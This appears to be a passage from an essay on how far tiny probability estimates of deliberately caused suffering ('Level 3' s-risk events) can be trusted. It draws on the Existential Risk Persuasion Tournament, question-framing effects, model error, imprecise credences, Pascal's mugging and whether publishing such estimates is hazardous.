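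Suppose, for illustration, that "somebody causes a Level 3 event" has a support of 1 and "nobody does" has a support of 199. The judged probability is 0.5%. If the forecaster then lists four routes to such an event and each seems to deserve a support of 0.6, the total rises to 2.4 and the judged probability to 1.2%. Some of that increase may be justified if the list includes a route the forecaster had forgotten. But the forecaster has not yet listed the ways a Level 3 event could fail to happen, such as rulers who never want it, rivals who prevent it and digital minds that feel nothing. If listing them doubles the support for "nobody does" to about 400, the judged probability falls back to 0.6%.

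## How far such small probabilities can be trusted

The worked example gave a 0.0016 chance of a Level 3 event by one route. Every input was a judgement, and a different reference class, tail exponent or assumption about correlated steps can change such an estimate by a factor of two to more than a thousand. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well people judge probabilities this small.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

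The Forecasting Research Institute studied long-range risk forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). Superforecasters have unusually accurate records on questions that resolve within about two years. The experts mostly worked on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

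Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' reasoning. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on this process. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecaster, so they offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

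| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups disagreed by a factor of six or more about every kind of extinction in the table. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. They said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time one of them had forgotten his own reasoning, and that many notes were hasty.

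The disagreement may also have reflected outlook more than evidence. People who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, although these risks have little in common. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where such risks are a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A survey about deliberate suffering would probably attract an even less typical group.

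By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would also forecast Level 3 events very well until one began.

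The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers therefore could not use that accuracy, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

Other forecasters with good records disagree with these superforecasters. Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, reported in 2022 that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. That is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI. The two figures measure different things, since an existential catastrophe can leave people alive, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

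### Why skill with common events does not carry over

Forecasters learn to be well calibrated by making many predictions and checking how they turn out. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time will notice within a few dozen questions. For tiny probabilities, this takes far too long. Distinguishing a probability of 4 in 100,000 from one of 8 in 100,000 would take something like 250,000 forecasts, which should yield about ten events in the first case and twenty in the second.

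Common scoring methods also give forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the error adds (p − q)² to the average score. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.001% adds about 0.0001, a hundredth as much, even though the forecast is too high by a factor of a thousand. A person could therefore be a superforecaster by this standard without knowing whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

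People can judge tiny probabilities accurately when they understand the process that produces them. Anyone who knows the rules of a lottery can work out that a ticket has a one-in-20-million chance of winning, without having seen 20 million draws. But experts can disagree even about a physical process with a long record. In 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the moon to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about one in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of extinction from asteroids at about one in a million. Given a 300-fold difference over asteroids, we should not expect much agreement about how likely powerful actors are to deliberately create prolonged suffering.

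Morris says that people mostly treat very unlikely events as having zero probability in ordinary life, but tend to greatly overestimate that probability when a researcher asks them to think about it. This is a problem for Level 3, because asking for an estimate is enough to turn the first error into the second. Stan Pinsent, who commented on Morris's article, thought people would say 0.001% when they should have said 0.000001% more often than the reverse, since almost nobody has practice with the smaller figure. If so, published estimates of exotic risks are more likely to be too high than too low. People who have never considered such a risk probably underestimate it.

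### How the form of the question changes the answer

A survey that accompanied the XPT provides evidence of this instability. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. They later showed the same group ten examples of other probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

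These answers differ by a factor of more than 600,000. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the effect of each is unknown. Asking for a percentage may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 99, while listing examples such as the one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president may lead them to choose much smaller numbers. The lower median isn't obviously better, since it would make human extinction less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Most respondents probably had no stable belief for either question to measure.

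One of the Institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the change of format to affect experts and superforecasters less, because experts usually already have an opinion and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic replied that the effect could still be large. If the change lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a 2% risk would become one in 50,000.

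Experts are also prone to such effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers about future milestones in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%. Others gave a year and asked for the probability. Both kinds of question should have produced the same probability curve, but the researchers' answers produced different ones.

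To find out whether better methods help, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to test whether well-paid top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the experimenters know the true rate. It also proposed asking for comparisons, such as whether an event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested choosing an order of magnitude, then narrowing it down, and finally checking for conflicting answers. These ideas are sensible, and comparisons seem especially suited to Level 3, but the Institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work when it reported on the resolved questions.

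### The published estimates

No structured survey seems to have asked forecasters or researchers for the probability of an s-risk, or of deliberate suffering at any of the three levels. The XPT's extinction figures can't substitute for such estimates, because extinction would leave nobody to suffer, at least on Earth.

There are only a handful of remarks by individuals on these probabilities. The most specific comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who informally put the chance of an AI's goal being accidentally reversed (a "near miss") at one in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. The table adds the nearest estimates from earlier sections.

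| Source | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Astronomical suffering by any route | None given | About as probable as extinction |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023 | The worst s-risks | None given | "Much less likely" |
| Buhler, written in 2024 | An agent sadistically causes suffering on an astronomical scale | Ever | "Very unlikely" by default |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 or earlier | An AI maximises the opposite of human values by mistake | None given | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,000 |
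| Caplan, 2008 | Totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Permanent totalitarianism | 100 years | 0.3% |

Averaging the table's estimates would be a mistake because no two rows describe the same event. The two rows with percentages are about tyranny, not suffering. Only Buhler's row is limited to suffering that someone wants for its own sake, and he gives no number. The table is more useful for checking claims that "researchers think" the risk is some particular size.

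### When the argument itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a more general weakness of small estimates. Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a negligible chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that such an estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. It leaves out model error, the possibility that the physicists relied on a false theory, applied a true one to the wrong model, or miscalculated.

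Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Roughly 90% of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Refining the original figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the total. To bring it below two in a million, we would have to be 99.9% sure of the argument.

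Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Even perfect arithmetic would not have corrected that error. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

For s-risks, the formula is most useful against very confident dismissals. Someone might argue that a misaligned AI would have no reason to create minds that suffer, because a goal involving such minds would take at least 200 more bits to specify than a simple one. If every extra bit halves the probability, the probability of such a goal is less than 10⁻⁶⁰. But developers train AI systems on human writing and human tasks rather than picking goals at random, so a goal that involves people may be far more likely than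 a count of bits implies. If there is even a one-in-1,000 chance that this objection is right, and a one-in-10,000 risk if it is, the total probability is at least one in 10 million, and the 10⁻⁶⁰ is negligible.

Model error can also lower an estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the four-factor model behind the worked example's 0.0016 is badly wrong. If the true risk in that case is one in 100,000, the total falls to about 0.0011. If it is 2%, the total rises to about 0.007. Choosing this fallback figure is the hard part. For an asteroid, we can use a cruder count of past impacts, but Level 3 has no such record, so the forecaster needs another argument, which could itself be flawed.

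The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If either argument would be enough to establish the low risk, the total risk in the original example drops to about 1.1 in a million. Few authors have written about deliberate suffering, so the literature offers little of this protection.

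### One number, a range or nothing

People who accept all these difficulties still disagree about what to do next. For example, a programme might reduce the probability of a Level 3 event by 1% of its present value, p. If the event would involve 100 billion person-years of suffering (the invented figure used before), the programme would prevent an average of 0.01 × p × 100 billion person-years, or a billion times p. If the same money could instead relieve 10,000 person-years for certain, the programme is better on expected suffering alone when p is above one in 100,000.

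A funder has to accept or reject the programme, and in doing so acts as though p were above or below one in 100,000. It seems better to do this openly by stating a single credence that others can criticise. Words are a poor substitute for a number because people can mean very different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

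The usual objection to giving a single number is that it doesn't show how little evidence supports it. A forecaster could give 0.0016 for a well-understood machine failure and 0.0016 for Level 3, and the two estimates would look equally reliable. Forecasters can partly fix this by also reporting how much their estimate could change after, say, another month of research. Ten heads in a row, for example, should change someone's 50% credence that an unfamiliar coin will land heads, but not if they know the coin is fair. But if an estimate could easily change by a factor of 1,000, the original number may be of little use.

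A probability estimate can be given as a range instead of a single number, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any value of p from one in a million to one in 100. The programme then prevents between 1,000 and 10 million person-years on average. Under a common rule, one option is better than another only if it is better for every value in the range. Here each option is better for some values, so neither is better overall. Defenders say this is honest, because nothing in the evidence favours 0.0016 over 0.0008 and acting on the difference would be arbitrary.

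The philosopher Adam Elga made the best-known objection to using a range of probabilities in 2010. One bet loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Together they guarantee $5. But someone whose credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse the first bet and then the second, since each has an expected loss at some values in the range. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person would consider both bets as one plan. That works when the bets are known in advance, but in real life they often aren't. The end points of a range are also as hard to justify as a single number.

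Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes the case for imprecision further in a series of essays on unawareness. Forecasters can assign probabilities only to possibilities they have thought of, at least roughly, and they haven't thought of most of what could happen in the far future. DiGiovanni concludes that we often have no basis for calling one action better or worse than another when we count all their consequences impartially. Buhler applies this to sadism. A programme to keep sadists out of power might fail, or it might succeed and still increase suffering through some unforeseen effect. He says we can't set such effects aside.

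The obvious objection is that this argument would also apply to pulling a child out of a pond, which has unforeseeable effects over millions of years too. Yet hardly anyone concludes that we have no reason to do it. DiGiovanni can answer that our reason to save the child never depended on those effects. This is plausible, but it is less helpful to people who want to prevent Level 3 events, because their case depends almost entirely on the long-term future. Unawareness is less of a threat to the forecast itself. Unknown routes to such an event and unknown obstacles to it are reasons to widen the range around p in both directions.

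One option is to ignore very small probabilities. The standard argument for doing so is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to harm an enormous number of people. However small a probability the listener assigns to this, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. A stranger with an extravagant enough story can therefore exploit anyone who always follows expected value. A Level 3 event could raise the same problem because its duration is unlimited. One solution is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000 because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such men did not worry about it.

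Other people's thresholds are much lower. Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* (summarised in Future Matters) lists risks of around one in a million that society takes seriously, for example in aviation safety and asteroid defence. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that even smaller probabilities, such as the chance of casting the deciding vote in a very large election, should count if they rest on solid evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't help much with Level 3, where forecasters lack solid evidence.

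Anyone who uses a threshold also has to specify which probability it applies to. The 0.0016 is well above both one in 10,000 and one in a million. The chance that the imagined programme makes the difference is only 1% of that, or 16 in a million, which Buffon would ignore but Lewis's examples suggest we shouldn't. And if a forecaster spread the 0.0016 evenly over a thousand years, each day's risk would be about four in a billion. Ignoring the risk on each day because it is so small would mean ignoring the entire 0.0016. Defenders of a threshold could apply it to the total over the full period, but they would still have to explain why they set it at that level and not slightly lower.

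The case for ignoring the risk is therefore weaker than the comparison to Pascal's mugging suggests, unless credible estimates fall by several more orders of magnitude. A range of probabilities seems to fit the evidence best, but a funder who uses one will still need a way to decide what to do if the break-even probability falls within it.

### Whether to publish at all

A forecaster may have a reason not to publish an estimate. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* describes what Buhler calls a saliency hazard: research on sadism, or a campaign against it, could spread the ideas behind it and so give it more influence. Buhler thinks sadism is unlikely to lead anyone to cause astronomical suffering by default. If the risk is that low, even a small increase from publicity could outweigh the benefit of the research.

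A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, is a partial precedent. He wrote that his side had noticed the potential of biological weapons only after its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. But he already wanted to kill large numbers of people, so the warnings only suggested a way to do it.

An abstract estimate of the probability of deliberate suffering is unlikely to inspire anyone to cause it, because the idea is already familiar. Descriptions of eternal torment are thousands of years old, and survey participants in six countries knew the idea well enough to have opinions about it. Vivid scenarios and advice that would make threats more effective are more worrying. Publicity could even help if it persuaded people that sadism is horrible and encouraged those with sadistic impulses to resist them. Buhler mentions this possibility but leaves the overall effect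 open. He asks whether historical data or experiments could show what happens when such traits become widely known, but nobody seems to have done that research.

Secrecy can also make the estimate less reliable. If researchers leave out the details of a scenario, outsiders can't look for missing steps or give their own probabilities, and a small group that checks only its own work is more likely to overlook a flaw. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the factors, ranges and reasoning, and showing the most dangerous details only to a few reviewers who did not help write them.
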